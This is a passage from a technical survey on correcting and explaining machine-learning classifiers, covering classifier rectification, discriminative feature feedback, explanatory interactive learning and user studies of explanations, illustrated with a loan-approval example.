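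Coste-Marquis and Marquis illustrate the method with a bank employee, Alice, whose predictor refuses a loan to Bob, who has a low income, has repaid an earlier loan and has no debts. The predictor grants loans to people with high incomes who haven't repaid an earlier loan, and to people with low incomes who have debts. Alice supplies one rule that grants the loan to customers with a low income and no debts, and another that refuses it to customers who haven't repaid an earlier loan. After rectification, the predictor approves Bob's loan. When a customer has a low income, no debts and no repaid loan, Alice's rules contradict each other, so the predictor's original refusal stands.

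In the example, neither of Alice's rules applies to customers with high incomes who have repaid a loan. The original predictor refused them, so the rectified one does too, and it now refuses every customer with a high income. Rectification guarantees the corrections that Alice wrote down, whereas retraining on Bob's corrected case would not. But because rectification changes the predictor as little as possible, it doesn't extend those corrections to similar mistakes.

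The cost depends on the form of the classifier and of *T*:

| Classifier and background knowledge | Cost of rectification |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classifier and *T* as circuits over the features and the output | linear |
| Decision tree, random forest or boosted trees, with *T* as a decision tree | polynomial |
| Several labels, with *T* as "or" clauses joined by "and" | classifying even one instance is NP-hard and coNP-hard |

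The hardness in the last row holds even if the classifier has a fixed size, so it must come from auxiliary variables in *T*, which stand for neither features nor labels. A program may have to search through the values of these variables to find out what *T* implies about one applicant. For the operators that Coste-Marquis and Marquis defined in 2021, the search becomes tractable if *T* is a DNNF circuit, which, unlike a d-DNNF circuit, need not be deterministic. Converting *T* to that form can itself require a lot of computation.

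Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, study corrections that consist of labelled instances. The officer would submit "approve B" without giving a general rule. They adapt the postulates of belief revision and characterise the operators that satisfy the adapted postulates. There are several families of these operators, so a lender that accepts the postulates still has to choose an operator, whereas rectification of a yes-or-no classifier leaves no such choice.

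Both approaches need an exact logical representation of the classifier. Rago and Martinez accept a partial and possibly mistaken one, and they allow the system to reject feedback. Rectification, by contrast, always changes the classifier to agree with *T*. This assumes that the expert is more reliable than the predictor, as Marquis states in *Rectifying Classifiers*. If the officer is wrong to think that collateral is enough, the rectified classifier will make the same mistake.

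### When the rules and the model disagree

An edited knowledge base may no longer describe the model accurately. After the developer's correction, the base approves B but *f* still rejects B, so an explanation drawn from the base would describe a decision that the lender doesn't make. The argumentative exchanges described earlier have the same limitation.

Rago and Martinez acknowledge that feedback changes only the logical representation. They propose that the system could measure how far the base has moved from the original, using τ-coherence or another distance, and treat a large distance as a sign that the model needs retraining. They don't propose a particular threshold.

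Coste-Marquis and Marquis define a *knowledge compliance degree*, the share of all instances on which the classifier complies with *T*. For the officer's rule it is 15/16, because the twelve applicants whom the rule doesn't cover count as compliant. Among only the applicants with verified income and collateral, it is 3/4, the same as the rule's coherence. When the degree is low, they suggest retraining the classifier, possibly after cleaning the training data. If the degree is lower among instances with a particular feature value, the training data may record that feature incorrectly. Computing the degree is #P-hard in general but takes polynomial time for some kinds of circuit, including ordered binary decision diagrams that test features in the same order.

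Neither measure shows whether the model or the officer is wrong. A low value could mean that the model needs retraining or that the officer has misunderstood lending policy. In the deployed setting, no gap appears at all if the system narrows every conflicting rule until it agrees with the model. The base would remain perfectly coherent even if a hundred officers objected to B's rejection. To detect these objections, the lender would have to record the feedback that the system had narrowed or rejected.

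A lender that uses the rectified circuit for its decisions has no such gap, because the correction takes effect at once. For random forests and boosted trees, the rectified classifier is a model of the same type, so it can replace the old one directly. But if the lender later trains a new model from its records, it has to apply *T* again, because the new model may not satisfy it.

Belief change can also replace conventional training. In *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, Schwind, Inoue and colleagues define a learning method for yes-or-no classification using *improvement operators*, a class of operators for repeated belief change. They test the method empirically.

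## User corrections as information for learning

Rectification enforces the rules that an officer writes down and changes nothing else. A lender could instead treat the officer's corrections as evidence about the right rule and let a learning program generalise from them. The lender would lose that guarantee, but the program might also fix mistakes the officer hasn't seen.

A correction to an explanation can carry much more information than a corrected label. Four yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different lending rules. If the officer gives the right decision for one applicant, half of these rules remain. If she says that a guarantor never makes a difference, only 256 remain, because the rule must then give the same decision to both applicants in each of the eight pairs that differ only in whether they have a guarantor. Her statement provides as much information as eight labels, provided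 that she is right, all rules were equally plausible beforehand, and the learner can use everything she said.

### Naming the feature that separates two cases

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, define a protocol in which the teacher says what distinguishes two instances. Each round goes as follows:

1. A new instance arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and, as an explanation, cites an earlier instance with that label.
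3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that is true of the new instance and false of the cited one.

In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and lives in water. Some mammals also live in water, so this feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, but it only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses.

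The *component model* makes this precise by assuming that the teacher has divided all instances into *m* groups hidden from the learner. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, a single feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. Any decision tree with *m* leaves provides such groups, one per leaf, because the test where two leaves' paths split is true for one leaf and false for the other. The tree for the lending rule has five leaves, so *m* = 5.

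Suppose the learner has seen only applicant A, whom the lender approved. It approves any applicant not yet covered by a rule and cites A.

Applicant B arrives first. The learner approves B, citing A, and the officer corrects the decision to a rejection. A and B differ in both employment and the guarantor, but the officer has to name employment as the difference. A's group contains everyone with verified income and long employment, and some of them have no guarantor, so "no guarantor" wouldn't separate the groups. The learner adds the rule "no long employment ⇒ reject" and stores B as its example.

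The next applicant, (1,0,1,1), has everything except long employment. The new rule covers this applicant, so the learner predicts rejection and cites B. The officer replies that the lender approves this applicant, and that the difference from B is the guarantor. The learner narrows the rule to "no long employment and no guarantor ⇒ reject", which is B's abductive explanation.

Three more mistakes complete the rule:

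| Applicant | Learner's prediction | Feature the officer names | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1,1) | approve, citing A | no verified income | adds "no verified income ⇒ reject" |
| (1,0,0,1) | approve, citing A | no long employment | adds "no long employment ⇒ reject" |
| (1,0,1,1) again | reject, citing (1,0,0,1) | collateral | narrows the latest rule to "no long employment and no collateral ⇒ reject" |

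The learner now decides all sixteen applicants correctly. If it had only memorised labels and approved everyone else, it would have made eleven mistakes, one for each applicant the lender rejects. The first correction reduced the number of applicants the learner would get wrong from eleven to five, but the second raised it to seven, because the narrower rule left three other applicants to be wrongly approved by default.

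### Why the number of mistakes is limited

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this algorithm never makes more than *m*² mistakes. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the rules, so there can't be more mistakes than conditions. A rule always covers the whole group of the instance that started it, because the features that the teacher names don't vary within that group. An instance starts a new rule only if no existing rule covers it, so no two rules come from the same group, and there are at most *m* rules. After its first condition, a rule gains another only when it wrongly covers a member of some other group, and the new condition permanently excludes that entire group. Each rule therefore has at most *m* conditions.

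For the lender, the limit is 25 mistakes, which is of little use when there are only sixteen applicants. But the limit doesn't depend on the number of features, so it would still be 25 if the lender's form had a thousand questions, as long as the right decisions still fitted a five-leaf tree. Rules that join several "and" conditions with "or" are, in general, computationally intractable to learn from labels alone.

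In a demonstration on 101 animals, described by 21 features and divided into seven classes, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A program, rather than a human teacher, chose each distinguishing feature at random from those that fitted. As with (1,0,1,1), the learner misclassified the sea snake twice, first as a fish and later as an amphibian.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018), one reviewer objected that the protocol seems to shift the whole effort of producing the model to the user. The lending example partly supports this objection, since every condition in the final rules came from the officer. However, she only compared two applicants at a time, and never had to state the complete rule or even know that she had one.

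### Teachers who make mistakes

The proof assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows up to *k* exceptions, which are instances whose label doesn't fit their group. When a comparison involves an exception, the teacher may name a feature that doesn't separate the groups.

Treating every exception as correct and giving it its own group can greatly increase the number of groups and the limit on mistakes. Suppose a lender should approve everyone, but the officer mistakenly rejects the one applicant who answered "no" to all thousand questions on the form. Two applicants who each answered "yes" to only one question, and not the same one, can no longer share a group, because they have no answer in common that differs from the rejected applicant's. This one error therefore turns one group into at least 1,001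 and raises the limit on mistakes from 1 to about a million.

Their algorithm, RobustDFF, is slower to believe the teacher. It adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has named the same feature more than *s* times, where *s* is the largest number of exceptions that could produce the same misleading answer. It also deletes any rule that collects too many conditions or too many stray features, which can happen only to rules that an exception started. The number of mistakes is at most

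(*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2).

This gives a limit of 6 for the lender who should approve everyone, with one exception. For the five-group lending rule, one exception raises the limit from 30 to 66. The program needs to know *m*, *k* and *s* in advance, although Dasgupta and Sabato say a wrapper program could search for suitable values.

When instances arrive at random, exceptions grow in number with the instances, so this limit becomes useless. A second algorithm bounds the rate of mistakes instead. If a fraction ε of instances are exceptions and a fraction σ could produce the same misleading answer, the long-run mistake rate is of the order of (σ*m* + ε)*m*, up to a factor that depends on how certain the guarantee must be.

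### What a named feature is worth in general

The component model describes only one kind of teacher. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) defines a teacher as any pair of functions, one that labels instances and one that gives a feature for each pair of instances with different labels. The learner is given a class of possible teachers but not told which one is providing the feedback.

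Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the lowest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee equals the *DFF dimension*. This dimension is defined using an opponent who chooses the applicants and answers on the teacher's behalf, and whose answers must always fit at least one teacher in the class. It is the largest number of rounds in a row in which the opponent can make the learner wrong, whatever the learner predicts and cites. A learner achieves this bound by always giving the answer that, if wrong, would leave the opponent with the fewest further rounds in the worst case.

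The dimension shows how much the value of a correction can vary. Suppose there are infinitely many features and one unknown feature determines the decision. An opponent can make a learner that sees only labels keep making mistakes forever, but one mistake is enough if the teacher also names a feature when correcting it. The learner rejects every applicant, citing one who has none of the features, until it is wrong and the teacher has to name the deciding feature.

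At the other extreme, the teacher might always name the feature "is this particular applicant". This feature is true of the new applicant and false of the cited one, so it satisfies the protocol, but it gives the learner no information beyond the label. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that the optimal bound is then the same as for learning from labels. A correction's value therefore depends on how general the named feature is, which the protocol alone doesn't determine.

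They also study teachers who depart from their own functions in up to *k* rounds. If the dimension is *d*, a learner can run the optimal algorithm and restart it after *d* + 1 mistakes, since that many mistakes prove at least one answer was faulty. The learner then makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. For some classes, no algorithm can do much better. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, the upper limit is 65, and an opponent can force an expected 53 mistakes. The proof uses a cryptographic method for splitting a secret into parts, so that the teacher's answers about one cited example reveal nothing until the learner has *d* of them. If that example's own label was faulty, the learner learns nothing from those *d* mistakes.

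Learning from labels is more robust to faulty answers. The best bound on its mistakes is *k* plus a term of the order of √(*kd*) + *d*, so when *k* is large, each faulty label adds about one mistake instead of *d*. Named features can thus greatly speed up learning and still make it more vulnerable to a teacher's errors. The component model lies between these cases. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives an algorithm for it that makes on the order of *m*² + *mk* mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a teacher class determine how many mistakes faulty answers add.

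### Correcting the reason for a right answer

In discriminative feature feedback, a correct prediction ends the round, even if the learner was right by accident. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced *explanatory interactive learning* partly to deal with such cases. The learner chooses an instance to ask about and shows its prediction with an explanation, and the user can correct either. Their method, CAIPI, works with any classifier and repeats these steps:

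1. It trains a model on the labelled instances.
2. It selects an unlabelled instance, typically one about which the model is unsure.
3. It shows the user the prediction and the features that mattered most. To find these features, it uses LIME, a tool that runs the model on many variations of the instance and fits a short weighted sum to the outputs.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, she marks the features that should not have mattered.
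5. For each marked feature, CAIPI adds *c* copies of the instance to the training data, with that feature changed and the label kept.

Suppose the model approves A, and LIME lists the guarantor among the reasons. The officer marks the guarantor as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds (1,1,1,0) with the label "approve". The new example is correct, and it teaches the model that an applicant like A doesn't need a guarantor.

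The same procedure can produce contradictory data. The officer from the start thinks that a guarantor should never make a difference. If CAIPI selects (1,0,1,1), whom the model approves, her correction adds B with the label "approve". If it selects B, whom the model rejects, her correction adds (1,0,1,1) with the label "reject". Her opinion is the same in both cases, but the model learns something different from it depending on which applicant CAIPI selected.

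The officer also can't tell CAIPI that the model overlooked something, such as income, because in the experiments a correction consists only of features that the explanation wrongly included. Teso and Kersting say that when the prediction is wrong, the explanation is necessarily wrong too, although CAIPI doesn't require the user to correct it. But a model can consider the right features and combine them badly, and the officer would then have nothing to mark even if CAIPI required a correction.

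### Experiments with corrected explanations

The clearest evidence that corrections add information comes from a small artificial dataset in Teso and Kersting (2019), *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. Its images have 5 × 5 coloured pixels, and either of two rules could explain the labels: that the four corners have the same colour, or that the three middle pixels of the top row have different colours. Every image satisfies both rules or neither, so no number of labels could show which rule is intended. Corrections from a simulated user moved one type of linear classifier towards whichever rule they were based on. They had little effect on another type, which spreads weight over many features and so could keep using both rules.

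A larger test used photographs of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a neural network scored 97.8 per cent on the training images and 48.2 per cent on the test images. Adding one corrected copy of each training image, with the patch in a random shade, raised the test score to 82.1 per cent, and adding five raised it to 85.8 per cent. These 2019 results were obtained under generous conditions, since a program corrected every training image and always had the correct location of the patch.

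*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on a less artificial problem. The researchers selected 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, in which a classifier might rely on the background instead of the person. A simulated user marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant.

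They compared CAIPI with an older method called RRR ("right for the right reasons"), which changes the training objective instead of the data. RRR adds a penalty for each training image,

λ Σ*ᵢ* *Aᵢ* (∂/∂*xᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* log *ŷⱼ*)²,

where *Aᵢ* is 1 if the user considers pixel *i* irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *ŷⱼ* is the predicted probability of class *j*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large if a slight change to an irrelevant pixel would noticeably change the output. The table shows some of their 22 settings. "Overlap" compares the region that the explanation highlights with the person's outline, and 1 is a perfect match.

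| Method | Overlap | Accuracy | Errors on men / women, as shares of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.316 | 74.58% | 46.2% / 53.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain images, 1 copy | 0.343 | 75.42% | 47.2% / 52.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain images, 5 copies | 0.229 | 71.19% | 51.3% / 48.7% |
| CAIPI, confident images, 5 copies | 0.502 | 66.10% | 48.0% / 52.0% |
| RRR, confident images | 0.356 | 72.35% | 47.0% / 53.0% |
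| CAIPI and RRR, confident images, 1 copy | 0.463 | 74.85% | 46.8% / 53.2% |

Satriani and colleagues conclude that corrections direct the model towards the person and can make it fairer, usually with some loss of accuracy. The evidence is fairly good for focus but weak for fairness. In the setting with the best overlap, errors were divided more evenly between women and men than before, but both groups had more of them. Per 100 test images, errors on women rose from about 13.7 to 17.6, and errors on men from about 11.7 to 16.3. The setting with the worst overlap had the most even division of errors, which suggests that focus and balance were largely unrelated. The largest gain in accuracy, 0.84 percentage points, amounts to about two of the 257 test images.

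### When an explanation gives a model new information

In both of these experiments, the training data contained a misleading pattern that corrections could remove. Ordinary explanations of why an instance has its label may not help at all. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to use them:

- As a *target*, the explanation is something that the model must learn to produce along with the label.
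- As an *input*, it is something that the model reads before predicting.
- As a *prior*, it makes some settings of the model's parameters more likely than others before training. Penalties like RRR belong here, and so do extra examples generated from explanations.

They consider explanations most promising as inputs to the model. Nobody explains a new case before the model has decided it, so their system retrieves explanations of similar past cases.

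To study when this works, they built an artificial task. Each instance is a list of twenty whole numbers, and its label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first entry, the index, determines two candidate pairs of numbers, and the second selects which pair to count. For index 962, for example, the pairs are (80, 40) and (17, 27). A model could learn the pairs for all 500 indices from labels, but it has only ten training examples for each index, whereas an explanation gives the pairs directly. The task resembles a bank with 500 branches, each with its own lending rule, where an explanation of one decision reveals that branch's rule.

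Hase and Bansal vary how the explanations relate to the hidden rule:

| Case | What an explanation contains | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | both pairs, exactly | find one explanation with the same index |
| Evidential | both pairs, each number off by up to 2 | average several explanations |
| Recomposable | one half of each pair | combine explanations that supply different halves |

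They also vary whether an explanation is informative only for instances with the same index or also for those with nearby indices, and how often the irrelevant pair would give the same answer as the relevant one. Their model scored above 95 per cent on the task with retrieved explanations and below 65 per cent without explanations. On three existing datasets of human explanations for language tasks, retrieval did not improve performance.

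They explain the difference by arguing that an explanation helps only if it tells the model something it doesn't already know and can't easily work out from the input, and only if it also applies to other instances. Large language models often know or can infer what a human annotator would say. This finding concerned the models of 2021, but the argument applies more strongly to models that know more. An officer's correction is most likely to be useful if it concerns something local, such as a policy of her own branch.

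Hase and Bansal found only a narrow set of situations in which models could use explanations to choose between two features that usually agree, even though this is an intuitive reason for collecting explanations.

### Does the user know what matters?

Nearly all these experiments used a program that gave correct and complete corrections. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) instead tested 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether the classifier's mistakes came mostly early or mostly late.

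This is reassuring about people's attention, but the instructions had already told participants that the face was what mattered. A loan officer has to judge for herself whether a guarantor is relevant, and under the lending rule the answer changes from one applicant to the next. Even the simulated user in the gender study made the debatable choice of including people's clothes in the outlines, so a classifier that relied on stereotypes about clothing would have received no correction.

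A poor explanation can also mislead the person correcting it. Teso and Kersting warn that a model's early explanations may be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to irrelevant details.

### Does a corrected model stop using the feature?

CAIPI can correct only what the explanation shows. LIME relies on random samples, so it may return different explanations for the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the features it listed most often. If LIME lists an irrelevant feature that the model doesn't use, the officer's correction is unnecessary but harmless. If LIME omits an irrelevant feature that the model does use, she can't correct it.

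Even when the explanation is accurate, the model may satisfy the correction and still use the feature. Suppose the officer marks both collateral and the guarantor as irrelevant to A's approval. CAIPI changes one feature at a time, adding (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,0), both labelled "approve". A model that requires verified income, long employment and *either* collateral or a guarantor fits both examples. But it still uses both marked features and would wrongly reject (1,1,0,0). Changing all the marked features at once would reveal this error.

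RRR has a similar gap because its penalty measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network uses the guarantor through the term max(0, *x*₄ − 0.5). For B, who has no guarantor, a slight increase in *x*₄ leaves this term at zero, so the penalty is zero. But if B finds a guarantor, the term becomes 0.5, which may be enough to reverse the decision.

Hase and Bansal review several studies in which language models trained to write explanations learned to write coherent ones, like those of human annotators, without getting any better at the task. They call this surprising and possibly concerning.

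An explanation that looks right after training is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked, especially if the training rewarded explanations for looking right. In the RRR and combined settings of the gender study, the overlap score came from the same kind of explanation the method used in training. The clothing experiment was a better test because the shade of the patch no longer matched the label in the test images, so a network that still relied on the shade would have scored badly. A comparable test for the gender classifier would be to put the same people in front of different backgrounds and count how many predictions change.

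## Measuring whether an explanation helps the user decide

A loan officer can read a provably correct explanation and then make the same decision she would have made without it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) therefore value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. They treat it as a *signal*, a piece of information that may lead the user to act differently. A task consists of the actions the user can take, the possible states of the world, a payoff for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before the user learns anything. For the loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse the loan, and the state is whether the applicant would repay.

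### When an explanation changes a decision

Suppose the officer gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and reviews only applicants whom the lender's model has approved. The model is right for 80 per cent of them, so her average payoff from following it is 0.8.

One kind of explanation might sort these approvals into two equal groups, with the model right 95 per cent of the time in the first and 65 per cent in the second. The officer would know much more about when the model is reliable, but she should still follow it in both groups, because overruling it in the second would be right only 35 per cent of the time. Her average stays at 0.8, so the explanation has no value for this task.

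Abductive explanations can do better. The lending rule approves five kinds of applicant. Four have long employment, and their minimum explanation is {*x*₁, *x*₂}. The fifth, (1,0,1,1), qualifies only through {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}. Suppose the five kinds are equally common, and 90 per cent of the first four kinds repay but only 40 per cent of the fifth. The model is still right 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the officer refuses everyone whose minimum explanation is {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}, she is right about 60 per cent of them, and her accuracy across all five kinds rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

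This gain depends on the repayment rates. If they were 85 and 60 per cent, the model would still be right 80 per cent of the time, and the same explanations would still be correct and minimal. But she should then approve both groups, so the explanations would be worth nothing to her.

### Three measures of value

These calculations assume an officer who knows the repayment rates and always takes the best action. Guo, Ustun and Hullman compare real people with such an ideal agent.

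Suppose that real officers without explanations refuse a random half of the fifth group, which makes them right 82 per cent of the time. With explanations, they refuse three quarters of it and are then right 83 per cent of the time. Suppose also that every kind of applicant with long employment is more likely than not to repay, so that nobody could be right more than 84 per cent of the time from the files. The three measures are as follows.

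| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the best attainable gain | the best use of the file with no file at all | 84 − 80 = 4 points |
| Human-complementary value: the gain people have not already captured | the best use of the file with the best use of people's own decisions | 84 − 82 = 2 points |
| Behavioural value: the causal effect on people | people who get the explanation with people who don't | 83 − 82 = 1 point |

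The first measure doesn't depend on the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so an ideal agent who has both can already work out anything it contains. Here she could read the employment status in the file. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that adding the explanation never raises such an agent's expected payoff. The explanation can help only people who use the file imperfectly, because they misread the features or don't reliably choose the best action given what they believe. Even they need some background knowledge. An officer with no idea how repayment varies learns nothing useful from "collateral and a guarantor" unless someone tells her how often the model is right in such cases.

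To compare explanations, Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate how much of the attainable gain an ideal agent could get from each explanation alone. In the lending example, the agent could get all 4 points. In their own medical example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a chest X-ray. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for no biopsy. The attainable gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information about the patient. Four kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and similar past patients, each supplied much less than 0.12 on their own.

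The second measure can miss people whom an explanation would help. It starts from the best use an ideal agent could make of their decisions, and to that agent, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. If officers had all the relevant information but consistently drew the wrong conclusion from it, the measure would be zero, even though a good explanation might correct them.

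### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the measures to data from two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions captured about a fifth of the attainable gain, which left a lot of room for improvement. All three kinds of explanation raised their accuracy:

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
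|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the words that mattered to the classifier | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |

The last row weakens the case that the content of the heatmaps produced the effect. Highlighting random words gives no information about the classifier, yet it had most of the effect of the real heatmaps, and the intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully.

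In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Some explanations carried a good deal of information about the right answer, but people's own decisions already reflected almost all of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their framework would have predicted the failure if applied before the study. That is plausible, though they made the calculation after the result was known. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions.

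The benchmarks are estimates. Each review's text is unique, so an ideal agent fitted to past reviews could memorise them and appear perfect. To prevent this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar texts before calculating what the agent could achieve. The people in the experiments read the full texts, which contain more information than the groups, so the benchmark is no longer a strict upper limit on their performance.

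A third application concerns a fact about a model rather than the world: whether the model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations described between one and five patterns of activity inside the network. Three patterns gave an ideal agent nearly everything it needed, but the decision-makers kept improving with more. They gained nothing from one or two patterns, and 2, 3 and 4 points from three, four and five, respectively. A language model stood in for the human decision-makers, so this result shows how to use the measures but provides no evidence about people.

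### Highlighting what people have missed

If explanations repeat what people already know, a program could try to pick out what they don't know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP for this purpose. Its version, ILIV-SHAP, applies the Shapley formula to the extra payoff that an ideal agent gets from the prediction when it already has the human's decision. A feature scores highly if it makes the prediction more useful to someone who has already made a decision.

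In one experiment, 421 people guessed the prices of twelve houses, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. The participants saw six features of each house, two of which the researchers had relabelled and rescaled so that nobody could interpret them. One AI used all six features and the other only the four readable ones. Added noise kept the first from being more accurate overall, and both had an average error of about 14 per cent.

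When the AI had all six features, participants who saw its prediction without an explanation reduced their error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores did not increase this reduction (5.88 points), but adding SHAP scores with the new highlights increased it to 6.94 points.

For the AI with four features, the highlights were associated with a reduction of only 5.31 points. The average across all three conditions was 5.96, so the other two must have averaged about 6.3 if the groups were of similar size. The highlights may have made decisions slightly worse when the AI had little to add. Guo, Wu and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept because they built the missing information into the task by hiding two features from the participants.

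They had estimated beforehand that people could gain 4.61 points from the first AI and 2 from the second. People gained more than that from both. This is possible because the estimates measure gains from the score that the best use of people's first guesses would achieve, and the guesses scored lower than that.

The same method also shows where people fail to use information they have. In data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, while people's own judgments contained about 15 per cent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30 per cent. One clue they underused was a flickering face.

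### Correct rules that make people play worse

A true explanation can still do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) test people on new cases and measure an explanation's effect as the accuracy of those who studied it minus the accuracy of those who learned from the same examples without it. They call the explanation beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. This test is stricter than the one in PXP, which uses message tags and requires only that the human changed her mind.

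The participants played either noughts and crosses or the Island Game, an equivalent game that looks different. Its two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain had learned a winning strategy as a set of logical rules. For example, its rule for winning in two moves is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty.

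All participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with the answers shown, and then chose moves in rotated or reflected versions of the first 15. During training, one group also saw explanations that the researchers had generated from MIPlain's rules. Compared with people who had taught themselves, this group did significantly better where the rules met two conditions and significantly worse where they did not.

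Ai and colleagues call the two conditions a *cognitive window*. The first limits how many possible theories a learner has to search through to arrive at the right one. For *n* rules built from *m* templates and *p* predicates, with at most *j* conditions in each rule, the number is

*mⁿ p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

With four templates, ten predicates and two conditions per rule, each additional rule multiplies the number of theories by 4,000. Ai and colleagues expect explanations beyond the limit to be harmful.

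The second condition is that applying the rules must take less mental work than solving the problem from scratch. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person would have to handle to reach an answer. A board position, for instance, counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. Counting pairs meets this condition because it saves the player from working through the opponent's possible replies. Ai and colleagues expect no benefit from rules that don't reduce the work.

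The window fits the results but is hard to use in advance, because the first limit differs between groups of people and can be found only by testing what each group can take in. A lender, for example, couldn't use the formula to work out how many conditions its officers can manage.

### User studies of logical explanations

Abductive explanations could easily fall outside such a window. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) warns that they may exceed the cognitive limits of human decision-makers, and that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic solution. The explanations described earlier for small neural networks averaged nearly 20 features.

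One response is to simplify an explanation after computing it. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this. Their explanations came from small logic programs about imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In one example, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves, and it needs water. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

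- *Removal* drops a detail that never makes a difference among the cases at hand. If every flower is spiky, the explanation needn't mention it.
- *Clustering* merges details that lead to the same result, so that "grows in water" becomes "grows in water or mud".

Participants saw two explained examples from each domain and then classified six new cases without explanations. Clustering significantly improved their accuracy, and removal significantly shortened their answer times. An explanation can therefore become easier to use even if people don't understand it any better. A study that measured only speed or only accuracy would have missed one of these two effects.

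Removing details carries a risk that this experiment couldn't detect. If every applicant an officer has seen had verified income, "long employment" would be enough to explain their approvals, and she might then approve someone with unverified income. Saribatur and colleagues chose which details to remove by looking at all the cases in each domain, including the test cases, so no test case could depend on a removed detail.

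Studies in planning and games compare logical explanations with other kinds. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) explains why an action fails by naming a missing precondition in terms the user knows. Nineteen of 20 participants preferred these explanations to a simple baseline, although they rated their completeness at only 3.2 out of 5. In a second test, participants who received them finished a game in about 44 seconds on average, compared with about 134 for those who received saliency maps, which highlight parts of the image. The first group also needed fewer steps (36 against 53), though the confidence intervals for steps overlap. In a study of model reconciliation described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), most participants correctly judged a robot's plans after asking about differences between its map and theirs.

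These results are encouraging, but the tasks suited the explanations. In the game, the user needed to know why a move had failed, and the missing precondition was the answer. A loan officer who has to predict repayment can't get the answer directly from a proof about the lending model.

### How giving feedback affects trust

Users who can correct a system may also come to see it differently. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In all three, the system stayed 80 per cent accurate and never learned from feedback, even when participants believed it did.

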